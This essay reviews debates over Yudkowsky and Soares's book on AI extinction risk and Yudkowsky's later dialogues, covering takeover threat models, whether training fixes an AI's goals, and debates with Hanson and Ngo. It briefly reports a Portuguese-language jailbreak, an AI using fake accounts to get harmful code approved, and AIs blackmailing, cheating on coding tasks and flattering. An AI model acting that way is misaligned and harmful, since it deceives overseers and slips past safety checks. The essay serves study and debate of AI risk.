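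Collier mainly objects that the book doesn't defend fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. She found just two sentences on it in the introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, which Collier thinks makes sense only if that system will be radically different from its predecessors. She also doubts that their emphasis on AIs being "grown" adds much to the argument, because Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he expected programmers to write AIs by hand.

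Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He says Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable little ability to improve itself because they wanted to show that their argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Even if we understood every part of the spacecraft sent to deflect it, we would have only one chance, because a failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. Harms thinks studying weaker AIs is useful, but as practice on an easier problem rather than an extra try at the hard one.

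An invented example shows how Collier and Harms can both be partly right. Suppose that whenever developers build a somewhat more capable AI, their method of controlling it has a 90% chance of still working. If AI advances ten such steps at once and becomes dangerous, the method has a 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, chance of still working. If developers take one step at a time and repair the method whenever it breaks, only a failure at the first dangerous system can kill them, and they have a 90% chance of avoiding it. Slow progress helps a lot, as Collier says, but developers still get only one try at the last step, as Harms says. The example assumes that developers notice when the method breaks. If an AI hid the failures, going slowly would lose most of its benefit.

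In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier admitted that she had used too strong a term for the leap the argument needs. She still thought that Yudkowsky and Soares needed an abrupt break with earlier systems to show that everyone *will* die, though she would have accepted the weaker claim that the chance of this was unacceptably high. She also doubted that intelligence alone would be enough to take over the world, because biologists had told her that the bioengineering in such stories would require many slow rounds of real experiments.

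One of Harms's allies replied that Collier had misread parts of the Sable story. For example, she thought Sable had invented its own way of reasoning in numbers instead of words, but its designers had built that in. Her best criticism doesn't depend on this mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares call the company's safeguards shallow and "clever tricks," and Sable's abilities deep, so the safeguards are bound to fail. Collier said this was only a choice of adjectives, and that the story was "a parable, not an argument."

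The ally then pointed out some real failures that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in passing. Companies had trained their models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users found that asking for forbidden material in Portuguese could help them get around that training. Because this really happened, it is better evidence than anything the fictional Sable does. Collier thought a record of past failures was a more compelling argument than the one in the book, although it supports great caution rather than certainty of doom.

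### The years in between

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, liked the parables. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he calls the audiobook narrator's performance of them hilarious and describes the first two parts of the book as the best introduction to the risk of misaligned AI available for a general audience. He recommends the book even though he rejects its thesis.

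Shlegeris objects to the claim in the book's title. Yudkowsky and Soares often say that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence *with techniques like today's*, and he has a good deal of sympathy for this narrower claim. But they also often leave out the condition. To defend the title, they would need to show that nothing that changes before superintelligence is built will make enough difference. By then, researchers may have had years of practice with powerful AIs that visibly misbehave, and AIs may be helping with the work. Shlegeris thinks those years will offer many chances to reduce the risk, and he found almost nothing about them in the book.

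The parables also omit these years. Nobody in the birds' story trains another mind, and the Aztecs don't have a decade to practice with guns that slowly improve.

Near the end of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares use an image that comes closer to the real situation. AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money as the last, except that the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. Let q be the chance that the next rung is the top. A company that cared only about its expected income would keep climbing whenever

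5 × (1 − q) > 1,

which is true for any q below 80%. The ladder explains why companies might go on even if they believed the warnings, which neither the birds nor the Aztecs can do. But the darkness is an assumption. People who share Shlegeris's view would say that climbers can learn a lot about the ladder on the way up.

### Cookies, dragons and Microsoft

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reject the book's thesis and complain that its case is hard to answer because it is "more of an extended metaphor than an argument." In chapter 4, the book's explanation of why training produces the wrong goals, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 about an imaginary AI called Mink, but found practically no experiments on real AI systems.

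S.K. called Yudkowsky's love of metaphors "an unfortunate quirk" that makes the arguments look worse without making them less relevant. S.K.'s short summary shows that a reader can find the premises, but it doesn't answer the more serious charge that no observation could count against them. Like Doomimir, Yudkowsky and Soares think that a trained chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives. Barnett and colleagues say that by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because we know a lot about why people bake cookies, and nobody selected the coworker from among millions of candidates for seeming generous.

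In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behavior by real AIs, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery, as evidence of "alien drives." Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human vices. S.K. answers with GPT-4o's unexplained obsession with spirals, which few humans share. Neither side said beforehand what would count as alien, so the same behavior can fit both views. When Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts in 2026 to get harmful code approved, one side could see an alien drive to finish the task, and the other could see the behavior of an overzealous employee.

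Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slow progress in AI wouldn't save us. They compare it to enslaving young dragons, which will roast their captors once they mature, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. They instead compare AIs to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but can't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time at a similar level of power, when people can still correct them. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft consists of people, most of whom would presumably refuse to help it conquer anyone.

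Barnett and colleagues make a stronger point about evolution, Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy for training. Evolution can only change genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly, which makes it more like learning than like evolution. One commenter replied that developers write only a simple loss function and a short rule for updating the weights, rather than choosing each adjustment, and that genes could easily hold instructions that brief. Harms concedes in *Max Harms's Shortform* that the evolution analogy is imperfect and of limited value.

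Another commenter objected to the demand for experiments, arguing that some dangers may not appear until AIs are very capable, so their absence today proves little. The commenter added that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a future AI might too. "Logical chains and structural arguments are still valid epistemic tools," the commenter wrote. That is true, but a valid argument still depends on its premises. Yudkowsky and Soares's central premise is about what training does to a network, and experiments on today's networks can provide some evidence about that, even if they can't settle it.

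Another reader wanted Barnett and colleagues to answer a better version of the argument, in which an AI's goals don't have to be alien because even a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous. Someone else replied that this would no longer be Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Bensinger and Davis had disagreed over the same question when they debated steelmanning.

### "Gibberish" and a djinn

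The newspapers were harsher about the style. In a Washington Post review, excerpted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, Grace Byron writes that the parables "sometimes read like gibberish, talking both down and up to the reader." (The excerpt's attribution to Byron comes from Book Marks, a site that collects reviews.) She still gives a fair account of the plain argument in chapter 5, that humans wouldn't make good pets, would have nothing to trade, and consist of atoms that an AI might prefer to use for something else. She seems to have followed that argument without needing the chapter's parable about birds.

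Marcus's *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* reports that the New York Times compared the book to Scientology. An extract on Book Marks' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same comparison and calls the parables "weird, unhelpful." Kirkus Reviews' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was kinder and credited the apocalyptic scenarios with "making the unimaginable feel real." These professional critics gave their own reactions and did not test what readers learned, whereas experimenters have run such tests with dialogues.

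Andrew Miller responded with a parable of his own. His *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, opens with an adventurer who finds a djinn sealed in a brass vessel. A sage agrees that the djinn would end wars, cure plagues and make the desert bloom, but says that it would then destroy every living soul. The adventurer politely asks why it would want to, when people would wish only for good things.

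Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares in most cases, Miller gives the skeptic the best question. Hashim raised much the same objection in plain prose, saying they hadn't satisfactorily explained why an AI with different goals would necessarily exterminate us. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that the djinn, like Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, only has to want something else a great deal. The adventurer could then ask how a djinn that grants such wishes came to want something else, which brings the argument back to training.

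### What went into the supplement

Defenders often answer complaints about gaps in the book by pointing to the supplement. The commenter who mentioned endangered primates told Hashim that nobody can cover everything in 233 pages, and that the website has far more detail and more recent experiments. But Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote the book to stand on its own and to cover "the entire core argument," so readers are entitled to judge the case by the book alone. Shlegeris read part of the supplement and thought it somewhat weaker than the book. He suspected that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues are better at simple conceptual arguments than at ones that need attention to detail.

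Lack of space doesn't explain all of the book's omissions. Collier found two sentences on fast takeoff, while Hashim found five pages on how nuclear reactors work and what went wrong at Chernobyl.

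## Two long dialogues of 2025: the machine constructors and the chess player

Within two months of the book's publication, Yudkowsky posted two more invented dialogues on LessWrong, where, unlike in the book, he could write as much as he wanted. "On Fleshling Safety: A Debate by Klurl and Trapaucius" is about 23,000 words long, and two robots spend most of it arguing about whether humans could ever be dangerous. "The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect" is about a small-town chess player who denies that anyone can simply be better at chess than he is.

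### What fleshlings can't do

Klurl and Trapaucius resemble the inventors in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*. Billions of years ago, Trapaucius put a simple self-copying molecule into the ocean of the then lifeless Earth to see what would evolve. On his last visit, 20,000 years before the story begins, he found two-legged "fleshlings" with stone axes and bows. Klurl insists on going there at once, and they argue all the way.

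Trapaucius is sure that fleshlings could never build a nuclear weapon. Separating uranium takes fast centrifuges, and a fleshling's stomach can't supply enough energy to crank one. Learning the science takes a trillion tokens of reading, and a fleshling dies after about a billion. He once made a fleshling spend its whole life looking at examples of 64-bit multiplication, and it never learned how. Klurl replies that Trapaucius stops thinking as soon as he finds an obstacle, while a fleshling who wanted the weapon would keep going. Fleshlings could burn fuel, build machines and divide up the work so that nobody has to understand all of it.

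Trapaucius then reveals that fleshling brains run at a ten-millionth of a robot's speed. Klurl calculates that 20,000 years is still long enough for about 60 trillion mental steps in a row, which ought to be enough to work out nuclear physics from scratch. He also sees that the slowness counts against Trapaucius's argument. If the fleshlings got from fire to bows with so little thinking, those inventions took less thought than he had assumed, and the next ones may too.

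### Why they might not obey

Trapaucius also stays calm because he caused the fleshlings to exist. Robots build their children to accept correction from whoever made them, a trait Yudkowsky spells "korrigibility" because it differs in detail from the corrigibility AI researchers want. Trapaucius therefore expects the fleshlings to change their desires when he tells them to and to give him their precious metals. The share he expects rises during the argument from half to two-thirds, then three-quarters, then nine-tenths.

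Trapaucius's evidence is that he has seen fleshling children obey their parents. Klurl answers that natural selection needed children to listen only often enough to survive, and that many kinds of mind would do that. His made-up example is a mixture of "love," "imitation" and "respect," which might not extend to a robot who turns up asking for iridium. Trapaucius says that korrigibility is the simpler explanation. Klurl replies that it is simple only in the robots' language, where it is a one-syllable word, and that it takes up many kilobytes in their own programs.

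Klurl also asks how natural selection would affect foxes that eat too many rabbits. Trapaucius suggests that foxes will evolve to breed less when rabbits are scarce, since groups that hold back will outlast groups that starve. But within each group, a fox that holds back leaves fewer cubs than its neighbors, so restraint dies out unless selection between groups is extreme. In the experiments Klurl describes, researchers applied such extreme selection by choosing whole populations for slow growth. Some individuals became less fertile, but others ate their neighbors' young. Trapaucius had started with the solution he liked and then looked for a reason evolution would produce it.

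When Trapaucius protests that natural selection isn't random, Klurl agrees and says that the question is how strongly it favors korrigibility. Suppose it favors korrigibility by k to 1 over each of n other workable designs. The chance of getting korrigibility is then

P = k/(k + n).

With k = 10 and n = 1,000, P is about 1%, even though korrigibility is the most likely single outcome. With k = 10<sup>12</sup> and n = 10, korrigibility is almost certain. One reader thought this was the best statement of the disagreement so far, but wanted numbers from the real world, because an optimist can reply that k looks big enough.

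Trapaucius finally falls back on the idea that reality is so complicated that some complication is bound to help him. Klurl compares him to a child who won't tidy a room because the world is so complicated that the room might clean itself.

### Karissa Sivar and the lie detector

The robots arrive to find an internet and thousands of nuclear missiles. Trapaucius thinks he has won because the missiles are too slow to threaten his ship and many people say they would do anything their creator asked. To settle the matter, the robots seize a woman named Karissa Sivar and build a lie detector. They tell her to answer some sums correctly and others incorrectly, and record how her body reacts each time.

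Karissa has read a lot of science fiction and some material about safety tests on language models. Whenever the robots order her to lie, she tenses her muscles and raises her voice, so that the detector learns to look for those signs. When she later lies about something important, she doesn't show them. She tells Trapaucius that he needn't come out of his ship unprotected, which makes her seem harmless, and then persuades the bored robots to hand over their scientific data and leave.

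People use the data to race toward superintelligence. Just before they reach it, a device that Trapaucius unknowingly buried in a mountain billions of years ago destroys all life on Earth. Something much more powerful had hidden machinery in every robot's mind long ago, because it wanted conversations like theirs to go on forever and a true superintelligence would end them. Trapaucius comes back for his iridium, finds ash, and is annoyed that nobody can win the debate now.

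One reader who had taken the piece for just another alignment dialogue was completely surprised. Another noticed that the ending partly supports Trapaucius, who had said that the galaxy was safe by default. It was safe because something kept destroying anything that might change it. The reader didn't find this comforting, since nothing similar seems to protect us.

### The argument about training

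As in "That Alien Message," humans stand for the AI. The robots stand for us, natural selection for gradient descent, and the lie detector for the tests that researchers run on their models. The familiar argument is that many different motives would produce the same good behavior in training but might lead to very different actions once the system is more powerful than its makers. Klurl adds that this can be true even when the selection is far from random.

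Yudkowsky explained in a comment whom he had written the dialogue for. Some effective altruists, he said, still hadn't understood that a set of training examples doesn't determine an AI's motives. They answered that training gives the AI a *reason* to have the right motives, or that gradient descent doesn't pick a *random* mind. He had little hope of persuading the main proponents of these replies, but thought that "maybe the people they propagandize can be rescued." A reader objected that someone who doubts AI will ever have dangerous goals could accuse Yudkowsky of the same mistake, because he also thinks that training gives an AI a reason to develop particular motives, namely the ones he fears.

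The story differs from AI development mainly in that nobody trained the fleshlings to obey Trapaucius. He left a molecule in the sea and went away, whereas AI developers reward their models for following instructions. One reader expected people to put vastly more effort into alignment than the two robots did. Another replied that people still spend far more on making AI capable than on aligning it.

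Davis, who wrote the dialogues featuring Simplicia, objected that the story never addresses the view real optimists hold. Trapaucius thinks korrigibility is the natural way for any mind to think. People who trust today's Claude models instead believe that Anthropic's training picked out an understanding of what it means to follow an instruction, which the models had already learned from human writing. They expect this to carry over to new situations well enough for practical purposes, although nobody can predict how a model will react to every odd phrasing.

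Davis thought Trapaucius had missed a chance to say so. At one point Trapaucius objects that, by Klurl's logic, the planets might be obeying a million laws other than gravity and ought to fly off into space. Klurl answers that planets obey an exact law and fleshlings don't. But Newton's law isn't exact either, since Einstein's theory fits better. Newton's law was still good enough to land people on the Moon. Davis granted that this is only an analogy and that the optimists may be deluded, but he complained that the story doesn't show why. He thought the earlier comparison with an alien actress came closer.

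These optimists think that k in Klurl's formula is enormous. Training can sometimes make it that large, as with the network that learned to add on a 59-hour clock even though an astronomical number of wrong rules also fit its examples. Trapaucius never raises this point, so Klurl doesn't answer it.

### The number that Twoicus feared

Yudkowsky says in his preface that "On Fleshling Safety" is best considered as nonfiction with a fictional frame. Klurl keeps mentioning possibilities such as markets, nuclear weapons and love, and all of them turn out to be real, but only because Yudkowsky set the story on Earth. A reader called Veedrac complained that an author could make any argument look foolish this way, by finding a real case where it fails, having one character apply it to that case while another scoffs, and then revealing what happened. Veedrac thought this was the dialogue's main fault,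 and that presenting it as nonfiction made the fault worse.

Veedrac wrote a parody in which Twoicus worries that a device will produce the random number 8,888,888,888, which he and Oneicus both dislike. Oneicus correctly says that this is improbable. If every ten-digit number is equally likely, the chance is one in nine billion. But he then gives worse and worse reasons, and finally insists that the number will be exactly 147. The device displays 8,888,888,888. This makes Twoicus look prescient, although he only refuted Oneicus's silly arguments, which did not make the number any more likely.

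Another reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that Klurl mostly says Trapaucius is overconfident, and claims only that certain things can't be ruled out. The text supports this reading, since Klurl says at the start that he expects Trapaucius to find nothing on the planet but a slightly changed molecule. The defender added that familiar examples are easier to follow and, because they are real, are the only kind that can't be fictional evidence. If Yudkowsky had invented aliens with invented technology, readers could have objected that such things might be impossible.

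Veedrac answered that praying and winning the lottery are real too, but a story in which somebody prays and then wins would still be fictional evidence that prayer works. The defender agreed, but said that story is unfair because most people who pray don't win. A story about someone who takes a woodworking class and then builds a good table is fair, because that is what usually happens. A story with an unlikely event can also be fair if the moral doesn't depend on it. If a poker player wishes on a star for a royal flush and draws a full house, the story can fairly show that the wish failed, even though a full house is rare.

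Veedrac and the defender never agreed. Veedrac pointed out that Klurl acts on his guesses by rushing to Earth and paying to keep the ship's shields up, and that readers are almost bound to be impressed when he turns out to be right. The defender conceded that some readers might conclude that the future is more predictable than it is, but saw no simple way to prevent this. Veedrac thought Yudkowsky could have chosen a different story.

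The defender has the better case in the first debate. People got from bows to bombs in about 20,000 years, and that one example is enough to refute any rule that implies it was impossible. But we can't infer from it how often such things happen, because we could only be reading about it on a planet where it did. As another reader noted, very few of many seeded planets might ever produce a civilization.

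Veedrac's complaint is stronger when the robots discuss motives. Klurl calls "love" and "respect" one hypothetical example among a billion, but they turn out to be roughly correct. A reader noticed that this undermines Klurl's argument. If there were as many possibilities as he says, he should never have guessed so well. His success suggests that thinking about what natural selection rewards narrows them down a great deal. Karissa's trick is also fictional evidence. It shows how a clever prisoner could fool a lie detector, but she succeeds because Yudkowsky decided she would.

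### Forty-sixty against a master

In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr. Humman of Skewers, Washington, believes that he is in the top tier of chess players, and that everyone in it is better at some things and worse at others. When an International Master, Mr. Assi, visits, Humman gives himself a 40% chance of beating him. Tessa, a sharp-tongued young woman, looks up what a 40% chance would mean.

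Chess organizations give players Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. A player rated R₁ should score, on average,

E = 1/(1 + 10<sup>(R₂ − R₁)/400</sup>)

points per game against a player rated R₂, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Assi has a rating of at least 2400. For Humman to expect 0.4 points he would need about 2330, since 10<sup>70/400</sup> is 1.5 and 1/2.5 is 0.4. Yudkowsky doesn't give Humman's rating, but a decent club player might have 1500. The difference is then 900 points, 10<sup>900/400</sup> is about 178, and Humman can expect 1/179, or less than one point in a hundred games.

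Tessa offers to bet at three to one. If Humman really had a 40% chance, a $100 bet would earn him $60 on average. He refuses because he would probably lose, and then decides not to use his favorite opening against Assi. After losing badly, he suggests that the two of them team up to make up for each other's weaknesses.

Humman says that no single number can describe a chess player. Tessa replies that Elo requires only a pattern in the results, not a number inside anybody's head. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. The formula also predicts how often, by multiplying the odds. If A beats B three times out of four and B does the same to C, A should beat C at odds of nine to one, or 90% of the time (ignoring draws). Chess results mostly fit these predictions, though they could have turned out like rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock and rock beats scissors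 but paper loses to scissors.

### Spinning tops

Tessa then tries to explain why they hold. She imagines comparing the moves that Humman and Mr. Neumann, the best player in town, would make in every possible position, and says Neumann's would be better in about 90% of them. A reader agreed that Elo works but called this explanation "bogus." Humman could reply that Tessa is assuming what she has to prove, namely that one move can be better than another regardless of the opponent. A move might be good against cautious players but bad against aggressive ones.

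The reader's own explanation began with the minimax theorem. Chess is finite, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is a way to play that no opponent can exploit, even if weaker strategies beat each other in a cycle. Someone else preferred Zermelo's theorem, that every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play, so a move that turns a win into a draw is objectively a mistake.

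Neither theorem reveals much about imperfect players. Another reader imagined two programs that never make such a mistake. One sets as many traps as it can and beats every human. The other offers a draw in every drawn position and gives its opponents as few chances as possible to go wrong. If chess is a draw with perfect play, the second program would draw with beginners and might never reach a rating of 1000, although nobody could beat it.

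For real games, the first reader cited "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops," a 2020 study by Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind. In the reader's summary, height on the spinning top stands for skill, and higher players tend to beat lower ones. The width at each height stands for the variety of styles that beat one another in circles. The top narrows toward its upper end, so Humman is right that such circles exist but wrong to look for them among the very best players. Another reader added that Humman isn't near the upper end anyway. Style decides games only between players of similar strength, and Assi would beat him at any speed and from any opening.

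apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) continues the argument as another invented dialogue. Someone called Forma wakes Tessa from a simulation and tells her that even chess programs disagree about which moves are best. Top players may deliberately choose an opening that costs them nearly a third of a pawn, by a computer's reckoning, because the opponent won't have prepared for it. Tessa realizes that it doesn't matter whether Neumann could play Humman's favorite opening, only whether he can play against it. Forma then describes a society where people play for interest instead of trying to win, including one who chooses moves by the digits of π, and asks whether their skill could be measured. Tessa has no idea. apriiori still grants that Elo works most of the time and that a superintelligence far better than all of humanity is possible in principle. This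 opponent is friendlier than Humman and makes Tessa think harder.

### From chess to superintelligence

Halfway through *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, the conversation turns to AI. Humman says that nothing can be smarter than a human, because a species reaches the top tier once it has language. Tessa asks whether he is smarter than a squirrel. Her point is that he obviously is, so intelligence can't be too complicated for one creature to have more of it than another.

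Humman also appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Tessa's example, a poor country needs an hour to make a sausage and two hours to make a bun, while a rich one needs two minutes for a sausage and one for a bun. If the rich country trades a bun for a sausage, it saves a minute and the poor country saves an hour. But if checking each sausage for rot takes the rich country more than a minute, it does better to make its own. Assi would likewise need longer to explain a position to Humman than to find a better move himself, and Tessa fears that a superintelligence would have as little use for us. Then two mosquito-sized robots kill them both. One reader worried that this would make people think killer robots are the only danger.

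Tessa's argument refutes the claim that greater intelligence is impossible or meaningless, but it doesn't show how much a given advantage in intelligence would achieve. Chess players start with equal pieces, and a strong player can give a weak one a fair game by playing without a queen. An AI would start without factories or an army, and how much intelligence it would need to make up for that is a separate question.

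### "Utter disdain"

Many readers who accepted the conclusion disliked the story. One said the "utter disdain" in the writing made Humman come across as a straw man, and nobody who disagreed with Yudkowsky would think better of him afterward. Another compared reading it to watching someone kick a dead horse for half an hour. A chess player pointed out that Humman is surprised when Assi castles early, which is standard advice for beginners, and thought this mattered in a story about people who misjudge how far skill goes.

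The reader with the most detailed complaint said that nobody with influence over AI talks like Humman, whereas informed people argue about how quickly AI will speed up its own development and whether models know when they are being tested. This reader also asked whether smart critics would resent being represented by such a fool.

Simon Lermen had already commented that real experts think much like this, and linked to an article in which people at Google DeepMind, as Lermen described it, used comparative advantage as a reason to expect that AI will be fine. The critic mentioned this example but thought the article was reasonable about the years when people and AI work side by side. Another reader described a colleague who builds software with language models and would stop a rogue superintelligence by pulling the plug or, if that failed, using a sledgehammer. Somebody else found that Garry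 Kasparov, then the world chess champion, had said as late as 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, though one did in 1997.

These examples suggest that Humman is more a weak man than a straw man. But Kasparov was wrong about computers without being vain about his rank among humans. And an economist who appeals to comparative advantage would know that it has conditions, whereas Humman says that it holds "always." Yudkowsky gives Humman common mistakes and a personality that seems to cause them. Not every reader minded this. One said that Humman was the best part and was disappointed when the story dropped his self-deception to argue about AI. Another sympathized with his values and wished that Tessa had been more curious about him.

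Several people suggested that a short version would work better. One of them had recently given a seven-minute talk on AI risk to a public speaking club, mostly about real cases of AI systems misbehaving. The speaker mentioned chess only to remind the audience how helpless they would feel against a grandmaster. The speaker reported that the audience was skeptical at first but not by the end.

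## Transcripts of debates between real opponents

Many readers who disliked Mr. Humman wanted Yudkowsky to argue with a better opponent. He has done so in public since at least 2008, and the transcripts record the skeptics' arguments in their own words.

### The man who invented the mouse

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for weeks on their shared blog about whether an AI could "foom," or quickly become far more capable by improving itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in more than 700 pages.

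Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool and asked readers to judge its business plan as investors would. The company owns tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson then said that Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

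Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tools. He asked why a small team of AIs could do without such a community when Engelbart's team couldn't.

Hanson accepts that tools can improve one another, but asks whether a small group could get far ahead of everyone else that way. None of Yudkowsky's invented skeptics makes this objection. Trapaucius thinks fleshlings could never build a bomb, and Humman thinks nothing can be smarter than a human. Engelbart's failure is also a real event, which Yudkowsky had to explain.

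Yudkowsky argued that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve. The mouse made Engelbart's team faster at some tasks but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI might improve its own thinking. This answer is reasonable but doesn't fully address the role of the community, because an AI that rewrites itself may still need thousands of small insights. The debate is then about whether it can find them alone.

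Hanson and Yudkowsky also discovered that they were using the word "unfriendly" differently. Hanson had listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, and had called such dominance "unfriendly." Yudkowsky objected that he used the word for an AI's goals and behavior, so a mind more powerful than all others could still be friendly. Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list and suggested more, many of which Hanson added. An author who writes both parts is unlikely to find a misunderstanding like this, because both characters use words the way the author does.

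A real opponent also affects which mistakes are exposed. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled that in 2008 few people thought you could make progress by using 10,000 specialized chips on a problem. He said that if he had been arguing with somebody who expected faster progress than he did, he might have discussed this and "gotten a chance to be explicitly wrong."

### An hour with Richard Ngo

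That conversation was part of a series MIRI held in late 2021 on Discord, a chat service. Yudkowsky first debated Richard Ngo, a less pessimistic AI researcher, with Soares moderating. Christiano, Cotra, Karnofsky and others joined later. The published log of Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation includes running summaries by Ngo and Soares. According to its introduction, MIRI fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, added links, and moved some messages for clarity, but cut nothing substantive except the names of people who didn't want to be cited.

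Ngo began by agreeing that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI would be very hard, but he expected AIs to do most of the work at some point. Yudkowsky replied that once AGI exists, only a few groups will have it for the first three months to two years. In that time, he said, one of them has to perform a "pivotal act," something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was releasing tiny self-copying machines that melt all the chips used for AI, though he said this wasn't what he would actually do.

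Ngo suggested a different pivotal act, having an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than having it design tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo called this a crux and asked why it was so dangerous if the AI was only solving intellectual problems and not trying to achieve anything in the world. Yudkowsky answered that everything an AI outputs has effects in the world.

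Ngo then argued, more precisely, that an AI trained mainly to make predictions might understand the world much better than people do but lack much of the mental machinery people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky compared this to wanting a system that is very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones. The comparison works only if understanding the world and pursuing goals are as similar as driving two cars of different colors, which Ngo doubted.

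Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing us. Yudkowsky said that it ruled out very little. He added that if proving theorems could somehow save the world, building an AI that did only that would immediately become the obvious line of research. He later imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He thought an AI with a huge memory and no deep understanding might prove the conjecture, but that helping with alignment was a completely different kind of task.

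Ngo argued that because evolution had hardly optimized human brains for science, it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true, but said Ngo would overestimate the difference until he knew what the two abilities have in common. When Ngo suggested that they discuss what that was, Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't had much luck explaining it before.

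Ngo took just over an hour to find the premise that the rest depended on, and Yudkowsky couldn't easily put it into words. A character like Amber would probably have accepted the example of the red and blue cars. Some true ideas are hard to explain, so Yudkowsky's difficulty doesn't show that he is wrong, but a reader who lacks the idea can't tell it from a mistaken intuition. Later events haven't settled the matter. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 proved an extremely hard theorem and did what OpenAI asked, but they are general-purpose systems, not the narrow mathematician that Ngo had in mind.

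Real opponents can share an assumption that neither examines. In their debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that genes pass on so little knowledge that every child has to learn about the world from scratch, which Ngo considered one reason people are so good at pursuing goals. A reader objected in the comments that most of the human genome is junk, so it should have plenty of room for more knowledge. Another replied that junk needs no maintenance, whereas natural selection has to keep removing mutations from useful genes. Ngo then explained that he had several obstacles in mind, including the difficulty of getting knowledge from a parent's brain into the genes.

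### Does Yudkowsky have a main argument?

Before MIRI published the first log, Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to summarize it by saying what his main idea was. He explained that people get stuck at different points, so he says very different things to different people. He also admitted that he sometimes looks evasive in the log, because he had arrived with things he wanted to say and Ngo with questions.

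Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter about new work in the field, drafted a summary that described Yudkowsky's "main argument." This was the familiar case that training doesn't determine an AI's goals, plus the claim that any AI powerful enough to change the world must be good at planning for consequences. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* includes the emails that followed, in which Yudkowsky asked people to stop calling anything his main argument unless he had done so himself. He said he had been answering Ngo's questions and would have answered other questions differently.

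Shah accepted this but still wanted to know how much Yudkowsky's pessimism depended on the argument he gave Ngo. Refuting the argument would make a big difference if his pessimism depended mostly on it, but would hardly matter if it was one of several independent reasons. Suppose four independent dangers each have an 80% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%, and removing one danger raises it only to 0.8%.

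Both requests seem fair. An author can give an invented skeptic whatever doubt he is ready to answer. Yudkowsky was right that real people have different doubts. But his critics need to know which arguments his conclusion depends on, or they may spend years refuting one he would happily give up.

Shah's draft also contained smaller mistakes. He had written that catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain an AI's goals. Yudkowsky preferred to say that he expected catastrophe by default, since he didn't want to rule out other solutions. Shah had also written that Yudkowsky thought it plausible, though unlikely, that a limited AI could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky said it was not plausible at all and compared it to "nonwet water." Shah had taken the word "plausible" from their shared notes, which described the idea as one of the more plausible miracles.

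Ngo also corrected the draft, which had him saying that limited AIs couldn't destroy the world because people wouldn't carry out destructive plans. He thought plenty of people would. Shah knew the field well and had the whole log, yet he attributed to each man a view that the man didn't hold. He could fix these errors because he asked them both before publishing, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff first saw the lines written for their invented counterpart after Yudkowsky had finished the dialogue.

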